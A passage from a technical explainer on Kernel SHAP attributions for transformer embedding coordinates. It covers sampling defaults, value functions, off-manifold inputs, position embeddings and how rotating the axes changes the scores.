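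With paired sampling, the default budget provides $n + 1024$ pairs of coalitions for $n$ players, which is always 1,025 more than the minimum of $n - 1$. This is more than twice the minimum for 768 players, but only 3% above it for a very large embedding with 32,768 players, which leaves almost nothing to average out the effects of interactions.

The library chooses only some of these coalitions at random. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* describes the rule in version 0.46.0. The software starts with the coalitions that have one player present or one absent, and includes all of them if random sampling with the same budget would draw each at least once on average. If they pass this test, it applies the same test to coalitions with two players present or absent, using the remaining budget. It then samples the rest in proportion to the Shapley kernel.

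For the first test, the required budget works out as

$$2(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right).$$

The threshold is about 2,283 samples for 196 players, so the default of 2,440 is enough. The software includes all 392 coalitions with exactly one patch present or exactly one absent, and draws the other 2,048 at random. For 768 players the threshold is about 11,076, far above the default of 3,584, so the software draws all its coalitions at random. The default falls below the threshold at about 210 players.

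The 3,584 coalitions sampled for the embedding would include about 500 of the 1,536 that have exactly one coordinate present or exactly one absent, so most coordinates would never appear alone. These coalitions have low leverage, which limits the effect of missing them.

*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* also found that when $n$ is even, the library does not pair coalitions that contain exactly half the players. It is unclear whether this was deliberate. For 768 players, the missing pairing affects about one coalition in the whole sample.

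The same paper proposes weighting each sampled coalition by its expected number of draws, given that it appears at least once. Kernel SHAP uses the actual number of draws, which depends partly on chance. In experiments on tabular data, the best version needed 5% to 50% fewer evaluations than the SHAP library for the same accuracy. For 768 players at the default budget, though, the expected number is about 1.2 for a coalition of one player and almost exactly 1 for nearly all the others. The weights therefore contain little randomness to remove, and the gain on an embedding would probably be small.

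### The ten-feature default

By default, the SHAP library returns at most ten non-zero scores for a 768-coordinate embedding, because its `l1_reg` parameter is set to `"num_features(10)"`. This setting selects ten players and gives all the others a score of zero.

SHAP introduced this default in version 0.47.0. The previous default, `"auto"`, applied whenever a run had evaluated less than 20% of all coalitions, as is always true for an embedding. It chose the number of players by the Akaike information criterion, which weighs the quality of a fit against its number of coefficients. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.47.0 to March 2025 but do not list this change, so a user who reran an old analysis after upgrading could get a different number of non-zero scores without knowing why.

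The scores still sum to the full difference between the model's output and its average over the background set, so the scores of the ten selected players must account for the contributions of the other 758. SHAP's documentation describes the method as based on a debiased lasso, in which a penalised regression selects the players and a second regression fits their scores without the penalty.

If the second regression has the usual constraint on the sum, the earlier results show how it divides the total. Among scores with the correct sum, the error of the full regression grows with the squared distance from the Shapley values. The best fit is therefore the vector closest to the Shapley values that has the correct sum and is zero outside the selected set $K$. For a set of $k$ players, it is

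$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \notin K}\phi_j \qquad \text{for } i \in K.$$

The selected players share the missing contributions equally, regardless of their own scores. In the three-coordinate example with scores $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$, keeping only players 1 and 2 gives $(1.75, 2.25, 0)$. If the coalitions are sampled, the shares are only approximately equal.

The distortion can be much greater on an embedding. Suppose the ten largest scores are 0.3 each, and the other 758 are small but add up to 6. Each selected coordinate receives an extra 0.6, so its reported score is 0.9, three times its Shapley value. The ten coordinates appear to explain the whole prediction, but they account for only a third of it.

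As with Lundberg and Lee's lasso, selecting players can reduce sampling error if only a few of them matter. But an embedding often spreads information over many coordinates, and then a limit of ten is too low. To get all the scores, a user has to switch the selection off. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* explains that setting `l1_reg` to `False` or 0 does this in Alibi, a package built on the SHAP library. The regression then has to estimate all 768 scores, so the user should also raise the number of coalitions.

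### Defaults in other packages and budgets in published studies

Alibi and RAPIDS's cuML also use $2n + 2048$ coalitions, but they have kept the older `"auto"` setting for selecting players. The same head, embedding and background set can therefore give ten non-zero scores in the SHAP library and a different number of them in Alibi or cuML. Alibi also warns users when their background set has more than 300 examples, because the computation is proportional to the set's size, $B$.

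For more than 16 players, ModelOriented's R package *kernelshap* evaluates all coalitions with exactly one player present or exactly one absent. It then adds batches of $2n$ sampled coalitions until it meets Covert and Lee's stopping rule, with a threshold of 0.5%, or reaches 100 batches. It reports a score and a standard error for every player. By default, it draws a background set of 200 rows from the data.

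For 768 coordinates, the limit of 100 batches allows up to 155,136 coalitions, or 31 million evaluations with 200 background rows. On a linear head for ten classes, that many evaluations take about as much computation as 14 passes through ViT-B/16. Explaining the whole network over 196 patches with the same settings could take almost 8 million passes through it. A stopping rule based on accuracy is therefore practical for a head but usually not for the whole network.

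At the other extreme, PnPXAI's *KernelShap* defaults to 25 samples and a baseline of zeros. By default it also groups pixels with an image segmentation algorithm, which can keep the number of players low. Twenty-five samples would be too few to determine a unique set of scores for 768 separate coordinates.

Published studies often use fewer evaluations than the SHAP library's default. *Plasma proteome dynamics of COVID-19 severity learnt by a graph convolutional network* (Gauthier, Tran-Dinh and Morilla, 2023) used 500 coalitions and 50 background samples, or 25,000 model evaluations per explanation. It repeated this for 50 people, for a total of 1.25 million evaluations, and reported that each explanation might take a few seconds.

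Gauthier and colleagues mainly studied proteins in blood plasma, but they applied SHAP to a separate neural network with 269,313 parameters that uses clinical variables such as age and hypertension. If each parameter accounts for one multiply-add per evaluation, an explanation takes about 6.7 billion multiply-adds, less than half of a single pass through ViT-B/16. The total is low because the network is small, and it is closer to the computation needed to explain a head than a modern encoder. The clinical dataset had up to 40 variables, so 500 coalitions gave at least 12 per variable. For an embedding with 768 coordinates, 500 coalitions would give less than one per coordinate.

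Other researchers reduce computation by using a smaller background set. *An interpretable machine learning framework for classifying human and machine translations* used 50 background samples "for computational efficiency" and explained every example in its training set. Halving $B$ halves the computation, as halving $m$ does, but increases a different error. Reports of a Kernel SHAP analysis should therefore state both $B$ and $m$.

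### A linear head needs no sampling

With a single baseline $z'$, the Shapley values for a logit of a linear head are $w_i(z_i - z'_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight of coordinate $i$ for that class. Averaging these scores over all the baselines in a background set replaces $z'_i$ with its mean, $\bar z_i$, and gives the scores for the whole set:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(z_i - \bar z_i).$$

This takes 768 subtractions and 768 multiplications per class, compared with 2.8 billion multiply-adds for running the head on every coalition. Only the mean of the background set affects the result, so the software needs to store only that vector. The developer can average over the entire training set without slowing later explanations.

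Suppose a coordinate has a weight of 0.5 for "fox", a value of 3 for this image and a background mean of 1. Its score is $0.5 \times (3 - 1) = 1$. A coordinate with a negative weight also gets a positive score if its value is below the mean.

Kernel SHAP is exact for additive models, so comparing its scores with the formula is a quick way to find a mistake in the setup. With the ten-feature default, for example, the scores will differ from the formula on almost every coordinate. SHAP has a notebook that evaluates every coalition for a linear function, which a user can use to try this comparison on a small number of inputs.

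The formula applies only if the coordinates feed directly into the linear layer. Many transformers have a normalisation layer just before it, which rescales every coordinate by the spread of the whole vector. If the cut point comes before this layer, changing one coordinate affects all the others, and the head is no longer linear. Moving the cut point to just after the normalisation layer restores the formula.

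### Logits and probabilities

The formula fails if the output is a probability. Take a head for two classes with the logit $4z_1 + 2z_2$, an embedding of $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of zeros. The logit scores are 4 and 2. The probability is $1/(1 + e^{-\text{logit}})$, which gives these values:

| Coalition | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | 0 | 0.500 |
| {1} | 4 | 0.982 |
| {2} | 2 | 0.881 |
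| {1, 2} | 6 | 0.998 |

Coordinate 2 raises the probability by 0.381 when added to the empty coalition, but by only 0.016 once coordinate 1 is present, because the probability is already close to 1. The Shapley values on the probability scale are about 0.299 for coordinate 1 and 0.198 for coordinate 2, a ratio of 1.5, compared with a ratio of 2 between their logit scores.

With more than two classes, a coordinate can affect the probability of "fox" without affecting the fox logit. If it raises the logit for "wolf", the probability of "fox" falls, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Its score is then zero for the fox logit and negative for the fox probability.

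Logits have a different drawback. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a coordinate with the same weight for every class has no effect on the prediction. It can still have a large score for the fox logit. To avoid this, a user can explain the difference between two logits, which is also linear:

$$\phi_i = (w_{\text{fox},i} - w_{\text{wolf},i})(z_i - \bar z_i).$$

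These scores explain why the classifier gives "fox" a higher logit than "wolf". A change that shifts both logits equally cancels out, so these scores are often easier to interpret than the scores for one class.

The SHAP library can convert probabilities to log odds with the setting `link="logit"`, but this does not generally recover the linear formula. According to its documentation, the library averages the probabilities over the background set before converting them. For example, two background examples with logits of 0 and 4 have a mean logit of 2, but their mean probability is 0.741, which corresponds to log odds of 1.05. With a single baseline and two classes, the results agree because there is nothing to average. With a larger background set, passing the logits directly and leaving the link at its default gives the linear formula.

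Probabilities are still the right output to explain when the question is about the probability itself, such as why a patient's estimated risk is 30% rather than 10%. Kernel SHAP can answer such questions, but even a linear head then needs sampling.

### Heads with hidden layers

A hidden layer has a similar effect to converting the output into probabilities. A ReLU unit outputs zero until its weighted input becomes positive, so a coordinate may change the output only when other coordinates have already brought that input close to zero. The coordinate's marginal contribution then depends on the coalition, and no single weight gives its score.

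Sampling remains practical if the hidden layer is small. With 512 hidden units and ten classes, one evaluation of the head takes about 400,000 multiply-adds. The SHAP library's default of 3,584 coalitions, with 100 background examples, then takes about 143 billion, roughly eight times the 17.6 billion for encoding a new image with ViT-B/16. For many explanations, the head therefore takes more compute than encoding the image.

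Gradient methods need less computation than Kernel SHAP. At each point on the integrated gradients path, one backward pass gives the slopes for all coordinates. A forward and a backward pass together take about as much computation as three evaluations. With 50 points for each of 100 baselines, integrated gradients needs the equivalent of 15,000 evaluations, about 24 times fewer than the 358,400 for Kernel SHAP. The number of points does not have to grow with the number of coordinates, so the advantage increases for larger embeddings.

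Integrated gradients does not generally return Shapley values. In the two-class example above, it divides the change in probability in proportion to the weights, which gives 0.332 and 0.166, while the Shapley values are 0.299 and 0.198. Both pairs add up to the same total, but neither is an estimate of the other. Seldon recommends specialised algorithms such as Linear SHAP and integrated gradients over Kernel SHAP wherever possible, saying they are faster and more accurate. This is right for Linear SHAP on a linear head, because it calculates exactly the scores that Kernel SHAP estimates. Integrated gradients is also faster, but comparing its accuracy with Kernel SHAP's makes sense only if the user wants the quantity that integrated gradients calculates.

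The choice therefore depends on what the scores are for. Gradient methods suit large heads, or monitoring systems that explain every prediction, as long as the software can access gradients. If the application calls for Shapley values, the compute for eight encoder passes is small enough that there is little reason to accept a different quantity.

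## What it means to remove an embedding coordinate

An embedding has no value that means "missing", so removing a coordinate means replacing its value with another one. The resulting scores explain the image relative to that replacement, and a poor choice can make even exact Shapley values misleading.

### Replacement values and the questions they answer

Sarpong and Commey list the common references: a vector of zeros, the mean, examples from the training data, and structured references such as a blurred copy of an image. Another option is examples of one contrasting class. The coordinate from the linear head above has a weight of 0.5 for "fox" and a value of 3 for this image. Its mean is 1 over the background images and, say, 2.5 over images of wolves.

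| Replacement | Score | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 | Why does the fox logit differ from the logit for a vector of zeros? |
| Mean embedding | 1 | Why does it differ from the logit for the average embedding? |
| Background embeddings | 1 | Why does it differ from the average logit over the background images? |
| Wolf embeddings | 0.25 | Why does it differ from the average fox logit over wolves? |

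Zero is a natural replacement for a removed coordinate when it means that a feature is absent, as it can after a ReLU layer, where an inactive unit outputs zero. Elsewhere it may be arbitrary. For example, a normalisation layer, before it applies any learned scale and shift, gives the coordinates of every embedding a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so no image can produce a vector of zeros at that point.

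Using the mean embedding gives the same scores as using the background set for a linear head, but not for other heads. Suppose that half the background embeddings are $(0,0,0)$ and half are $(1,0,1)$. The head $z_1 + 2z_2 + z_1z_3$ outputs 0 and 2 for these, an average of 1, but 0.75 for their mean, $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. The mean may also not resemble the embedding of any real image, especially if the embeddings form separate clusters.

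A user who wants to know what distinguishes this fox from wolves can use wolf images as the background. Explaining the fox logit minus the wolf logit is a different contrast, because it changes the output instead of the comparison images. A user can combine the two, and for a linear head the score of coordinate $i$ is then $(w_{\text{fox},i} - w_{\text{wolf},i})(z_i - \bar z_{\text{wolf},i})$.

A baseline that shares some features with the input narrows the comparison further. For someone refused a loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that those features get zero attribution. For an image, one can edit the picture, for example by replacing the snow behind the fox with grass, and use the edited picture's embedding as the baseline. Coordinates that the edit leaves unchanged then get zero attribution.

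### Interventional and conditional value functions

After choosing a population of embeddings to compare with, the user must decide whether the replacement values should depend on the coordinates that are present. Let $Z$ be a random embedding from the population. The interventional value function ignores the present coordinates when it fills in the absent ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(z_S;\, Z_{N \setminus S})\big].$$

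The conditional value function averages only over embeddings that share the present values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(Z) \mid Z_S = z_S\big].$$

The interventional version allows any combination of the fox's coordinates with those of another image, while the conditional version allows only combinations that occur in the population. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the two are equal if the features are independent. They always give the same value for the full and empty coalitions, so both sets of scores have the same sum, and a reader cannot tell from the sum which version the software used.

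Kernel SHAP with a background set estimates the interventional version, taking all the absent values from the same background embedding. This preserves the dependence among them and breaks only their link to the present values. Drawing each absent coordinate separately gives a third definition. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with the function $x_1x_2$ and a population in which half the inputs are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$. The average output is 0.5, but drawing each value separately lowers it to 0.25. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated the version with separate draws as the clearest, although it creates even more unrealistic inputs.

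### Two coordinates that are always equal

Suppose that two coordinates are equal in every real embedding, and that the head is

$$h(z) = z_1 + 10z_1(z_1 - z_2).$$

The second term is zero whenever $z_1 = z_2$, so the head's output for every real embedding is simply $z_1$. Suppose also that the mean output over real embeddings is 0. For the embedding $(1,1)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ for the interventional version, the values are:

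| Coalition | Embedding with baseline values | $v_{\text{int}}$ | $v_{\text{cond}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0) | 11 | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The value 11 comes from $1 + 10 \cdot 1 \cdot (1 - 0)$. In the conditional column, knowing either coordinate reveals the other, so each one-member coalition has the value $h(1,1) = 1$.

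With two players, each score is the average of the player's contribution when it joins first and when it joins second. The interventional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(11 - 0) + (1 - 0)\big] = 6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0 - 0) + (1 - 11)\big] = -5,$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.5.$$

Both pairs sum to 1. The scores of 6 and −5 depend on the head's output for $(1,0)$, an embedding that no image produces. The conditional scores depend only on real embeddings, but they would be the same for the head $h(z) = z_1$, which does not use coordinate 2.

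### The causal argument for interventional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation and approximated it with the interventional one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional expectation is the right quantity, and that replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional expectation makes the method worse.

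One can treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output. To find the effect of the inputs in $S$, one sets them to the values $x_S$ and leaves the other inputs alone, which causal theory writes as $do(X_S = x_S)$. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is the interventional value function. Observing that $X_S = x_S$ instead also gives information about the other inputs, and the expected output changes partly because of them.

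This argument does not require a causal model of the outside world. Janzing and colleagues separate the real properties of an object from the numbers the algorithm receives, and intervene only on the numbers. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves the word "causal" for methods that also model how the features affect one another in the world. In the case of an embedding, a program can overwrite coordinate 17 and run the head, even if no change to the photograph would alter that coordinate alone.

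The main example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $(1,1)$, the interventional scores are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional scores are 0.25 each, so $x_2$ gets credit even though the function ignores it.

Their numerical tests are weaker evidence because they are circular. The tests used linear models, with randomly drawn weights for simulated data and trained weights for smartphone sensor data. The interventional scores were closer to the correct answer, but that answer was defined as $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the weight, which is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The causal argument itself is sound as a description of what the interventional scores measure, which is how the head's output changes when someone overwrites its inputs.

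### Inputs the model never meets

The objection is that the head's response to overwritten inputs may be unrelated to its predictions on real data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that training does not control a model's behaviour on such inputs, which can fall outside the data manifold (the region where real data lie). If real inputs always satisfy a constraint such as $z_1 - z_2 = 0$, adding a multiple of $z_1 - z_2$ to the model's output changes no prediction on real data. This can change interventional scores, as it did in the example above, but not conditional scores.

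*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as dogs. If black is the baseline colour, the explanation of a dog photograph partly describes how the classifier responds to black pixels. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a case without an artificial masking colour, in which a model has three features and the third is always the product of the other two. Keeping the first two and drawing the third from another example almost always breaks this rule, so the model has to extrapolate.

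The gap also allows deliberate deception. Kumar and colleagues describe models that Slack and others built to discriminate on real data but behave differently on the mixed inputs Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanation makes them look fair. Frye and colleagues fine-tuned a neural network that predicts income from census data, adding a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, and the conditional scores hardly changed, but the average interventional score for sex fell to zero.

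An interventional score of zero is correct if the question is whether the network responds to the input labelled "sex". Frye and colleagues present it as a failure of interventional scores because the network's predictions were nearly as biased as before. The network could still infer sex from other features, and the conditional scores reflect this. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know about the indirect route. An engineer deciding which inputs to disconnect can use the interventional scores, which show the inputs the network responds to.

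Even a linear head that wasn't built to mislead can have this problem. If $z_1 = z_2$ in every training embedding, the heads $z_1$, $(z_1 + z_2)/2$ and $11z_1 - 10z_2$ make identical predictions on the training data. Their interventional scores at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros, are $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(11, -10)$. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, and the training method determines how the head divides it. A penalty on squared weights favours the equal split.

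### Credit for coordinates the head ignores

Critics of conditional scores object that they give credit to features the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. It used only three of its ten features, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional scores. A check that a model ignores a protected feature could therefore fail even when the model does ignore it. The null-player property still holds for the value function, but an unused feature is no longer a null player, because knowing it changes the expected output.

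Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. They add that conditional scores depend on which features count as players, even if the model is unchanged. In the two-coordinate example, adding a third coordinate that always equals the other two would reduce the conditional scores from 0.5 each to one third each. With ten identical coordinates, each would get 0.1. An encoder that repeats the same information in many coordinates therefore makes each one look unimportant, even if together they determine the prediction.

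In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither choice is right in general. They recommend interventional scores for explaining a particular model and conditional scores for learning about the data, and they test both recommendations.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They set each applicant's features to the mean one at a time, in order of their scores, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional order. This was nearly inevitable, because setting a feature to its mean in this model lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional score.

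In the other, more informative test, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. They first trained a lasso model, which tends to choose one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. They then trained an elastic net, which also penalises squared weights and so spreads weight across correlated genes. Its interventional scores reflected the correlations better than the lasso's did. How a head is trained can therefore matter as much as the value function.

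Frye and colleagues also provide evidence that conditional scores measure information. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and used its accuracy as the subset's value. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the average conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten. Conditional scores can therefore indicate which coordinates carry information about the class if the head is accurate, but they cannot establish which coordinates the head uses.

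The disagreement continues. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, says that a model's output for implausible inputs has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that baseline and interventional methods overemphasise a model's algebraic form. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version. Reports of SHAP scores should therefore state which value function was used.

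### Estimating conditional values for an embedding

A user who prefers conditional scores may still be unable to compute them for an embedding. Each coalition needs its own conditional distribution, so a run with 3,584 coalitions needs 3,584 distributions. The simplest estimate averages the head's output over stored embeddings that match the fox's embedding on every present coordinate, but coordinates are continuous, so usually no other embedding matches it exactly on even one.

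Sundararajan and Najmi show that all coordinates then get equal attributions. Only the fox itself remains in the average, so every non-empty coalition has the value $h(z)$. The first coordinate to join gets the whole difference from the mean output, and the others get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives each of the 768 coordinates $1/768$ of the difference, whatever the head computes.

Accepting approximate matches avoids this result but requires choosing what counts as a match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting values as equal if they lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The two settings gave different scores, and they found no clear way to decide between them. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) instead finds the $k$ nearest training examples, measuring distance only on the present coordinates, and takes the absent values from those examples. The result still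 depends on $k$ and the distance measure.

A model of the distribution can fill in values without close matches. If the embeddings are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the absent coordinates $A = N \setminus S$ have the conditional mean

$$\mu_A + \Sigma_{AS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(z_S - \mu_S).$$

For a linear head, the calculation requires only this mean. But $\Sigma$ has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 coordinates, and $\Sigma_{SS}$ has no inverse if two present coordinates are always equal. Frye and colleagues offer two more flexible methods. One trains a generative model to fill in the absent features, and the other trains a network to predict $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ directly. Errors in either model become errors in the explanation.

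Redundancy also causes a problem that better estimation cannot fix. Suppose any 50 coordinates determine the other 718. Once the first 50 have been added, later ones don't change the conditional value. A given coordinate is among the first 50 in only 6.5% of random orders, so its score mainly reflects how informative it is in small groups, rather than how the head responds to a nearly complete embedding.

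*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) avoids unrealistic inputs without using the usual conditional scores, by restricting the interventional calculation to the region where data lie. In the two-coordinate example, the only permitted embedding with $z_1 = 1$ is $(1,1)$, so this restriction gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ again.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, reject mixed inputs. Their method, DFAX, scores a feature by how much more common its value is among examples the classifier assigns to the predicted class than among all other examples. If the estimated density of the fox's value is 0.4 among predicted foxes and 0.1 among the rest, the score is 0.3. DFAX uses only unmodified data and doesn't need to run the classifier again once the dataset is labelled. But it considers one feature at a time,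 so two coordinates that are always equal get the same score, even if the head ignores one of them. The scores also do not divide up the output as Shapley values do.

Li and Ting accept that mixed inputs can show how a model behaves across its whole input space, but they consider this of limited practical use. For an embedding, this information is useful if a developer plans to overwrite or delete coordinates, because the head will then receive such inputs.

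### How far mixed embeddings lie from real ones

How much the objection to interventional scores matters depends on how unusual the mixed embeddings are and what the head outputs for them. Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how unusual they are. After the normalisation described earlier, every embedding of 768 coordinates has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, so the zero vector cannot be a real embedding. Yet it is only 27.7 away from every real embedding, while two real embeddings at right angles are 39.2 apart.

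A better measure accounts for correlations. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.99. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14 in real embeddings. If one coordinate comes from the fox and the other from an unrelated image, the standard deviation over many such mixed pairs is 1.41, ten times as large. The Mahalanobis distance reflects this change because it measures distance from the mean relative to the covariance. Its square averages 2 for real pairs and about 100 for mixed ones. A developer can compute the same quantity for the masked embeddings in a Kernel SHAP run and compare it with its value for real embeddings not used to estimate the covariance.

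Frye and colleagues measured the effect on explanations, using synthetic data with 20 features. In normal examples, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In outliers, the first five were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. A tree-based detector identified every outlier, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the highest scores. Interventional explanations failed in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed much less often.

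These errors occurred because mixing features from examples near 0 and near 1 created new outliers, which the detector flagged even when the coalition contained none of the five abnormal features. This is a severe test, because the detector's task is to detect broken correlations, and splicing breaks them. The error rates therefore do not carry over to a fox classifier. A head that responds little to differences between correlated coordinates would be affected much less.

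Comparing the head's outputs on mixed and real embeddings is a direct check, and it requires almost no extra computation because Kernel SHAP has already evaluated the mixed ones. The scores alone may not reveal a problem. Return to the head $z_1 + 10z_1(z_1 - z_2)$, and replace the baseline of zeros with a background set of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The mixed embeddings $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have outputs of 21 and 19, while the real ones have outputs of 1 and −1. Averaging over the background set gives $v(\{1\}) = 11$ and $v(\{2\}) = 10$, so

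$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(11 - 0) + (1 - 10)\big] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(10 - 0) + (1 - 11)\big] = 0.$$

These are the scores one would expect for the head $h(z) = z_1$. They look reasonable only because two large errors cancel.

### Position embeddings, which never vary

The usual background set cannot remove a component that is the same for every image. Many vision transformers, for example, add to each patch vector a learned position embedding, which depends on the patch's place in the image and not on its content. Replacing these embeddings with those of a background image changes nothing, so they are null players and their Shapley values are zero, however much the network relies on them.

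Likewise, a coordinate at the head that equals 5 in every image and has a weight of 2 adds 10 to the logit but gets a score of zero. The conditional version also gives it zero, since a constant carries no information about the image.

*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (Bruintjes and van Gemert, 2025) uses a different comparison to measure how much a network relies on position. Its method, Position-SHAP, treats the position vectors of the different patches as samples from one distribution and shuffles them among the patches to create background values. When a position embedding counts as absent, the network still receives a position vector for each patch, but possibly the wrong one. The scores therefore measure how much the correct arrangement contributes compared with a random one.

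They add up the scores for all the position values to get $\phi_P$ and the scores for the image to get $\phi_I$, and report

$$\frac{\phi_P}{\phi_P + \phi_I}.$$

This is a share between 0 and 1 only if both totals have the same sign. With $\phi_P = 3$ and $\phi_I = -2$, for example, it equals 3.

To test the method, Bruintjes and van Gemert placed small images in the corners of a larger frame. Some classes always appeared in the same corner and others in a random one. The ratio was higher for classes with a fixed corner (p < 0.01). In networks they trained on real datasets, the ratio was low for satellite images, where an object's position says nothing about its class, and high for house numbers, where the network must identify the middle digit.

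They also trained networks without position embeddings. Accuracy improved on the satellite images and fell sharply on the house numbers, as expected from the ratios. This comparison is stronger evidence than the scores alone, because the original network was never trained on shuffled position vectors, while each retrained network was tested on the kind of input it was trained on.

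## What a score for one embedding coordinate means

When a pixel region or a word gets a high score, a reader can look at it. An embedding coordinate is only a number with an index, so a high score for coordinate 17 is useful only if that coordinate has a meaning of its own. A general reason for doubt is that a developer could describe the same embedding with different axes and adjust the head to match, which would change the scores without changing any predictions.

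### The same network with different axes

Take a linear head with two coordinates and a weight of 1 for each. For the embedding $(1,1)$ and a baseline of zeros, the logit is 2 and the scores are $(1,1)$. Now suppose that the developer adds a last step to the encoder, which rotates every embedding by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The head undoes the rotation before it applies its weights $w$, which is the same as applying the weights $Rw$ to the rotated embedding. The embedding becomes $Rz = (0, \sqrt2)$, the weights become $Rw = (0, \sqrt2)$, and the scores become $(0, 2)$.

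Rotations preserve dot products, so $(Rw)\cdot(Rz) = w \cdot z$ and every image keeps its logit. Someone who saw only the images and the logits could not tell the two networks apart, even though the coordinates contribute equally in one network and the second coordinate contributes everything in the other.

Rotating by an angle $\theta$ gives scores of $1 - \sin 2\theta$ and $1 + \sin 2\theta$, so a 15-degree rotation gives $(0.5, 1.5)$. If the original weights are instead $(1,-1)$, the scores for the same embedding are $(1,-1)$, which suggests two strong and opposite effects. But after the 45-degree rotation, the weights are $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and the embedding is $(0,\sqrt2)$, so both scores are zero.

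With 768 coordinates, the developer can choose a rotation that puts the first axis along the weight vector for "fox". The first coordinate then gets the whole difference in the fox logit, and the other 767 get zero for every image. A head for ten classes has ten weight vectors, so a rotation can place them all in the space spanned by the first ten axes. The other 758 coordinates then get zero for every class. The number of coordinates with nonzero scores therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as on the head.

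Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change its score, because doubling the coordinate halves its weight. Only mixing coordinates changes the scores. If the developer may stretch the axes as well as rotate them, then for any one image with a non-zero total, they can choose axes that produce any set of scores with that total. One such choice makes the embedding differ from the baseline by 1 in every coordinate and makes the weights equal the desired scores.

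### What a rotation leaves unchanged

Rotation doesn't change the total of the scores, because the total is the difference between two outputs of the network. For a linear head, it also doesn't change the combined score of a group of coordinates, as long as it mixes the members of the group only with one another. For example, if the developer rotates only coordinates 1 and 2, the sum of their scores stays the same, and so does the score of every other coordinate.

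A nonlinear head needs more care. Take the head $h(z) = z_1z_2z_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros. By symmetry, each coordinate scores $1/3$. Now rotate coordinates 1 and 2 by 45 degrees and call the results $u_1$ and $u_2$. The embedding becomes $(0, \sqrt2, 1)$, and the head becomes

$$\frac{u_2^2 - u_1^2}{2}\,z_3.$$

The first coordinate now equals its baseline value, so it is a null player. The other two share the output equally and score $1/2$ each. Coordinate 3's score has risen from $1/3$ to $1/2$, although the rotation did not change that coordinate.

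Treating coordinates 1 and 2 as a single player prevents this. They are then always present or absent together, so each coalition has the same value under either set of axes. The pair and coordinate 3 each score $1/2$, before and after the rotation. Scoring coordinates 1 and 2 separately and adding their scores instead gives the pair $2/3$ with the original axes. The two methods agree if no more than two coordinates interact at a time, as in a linear head.

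### Can training make some axes special?

One objection is that nobody rotates the embedding in practice. A trained network keeps the axes it had during training, and training can affect those axes differently from other directions.

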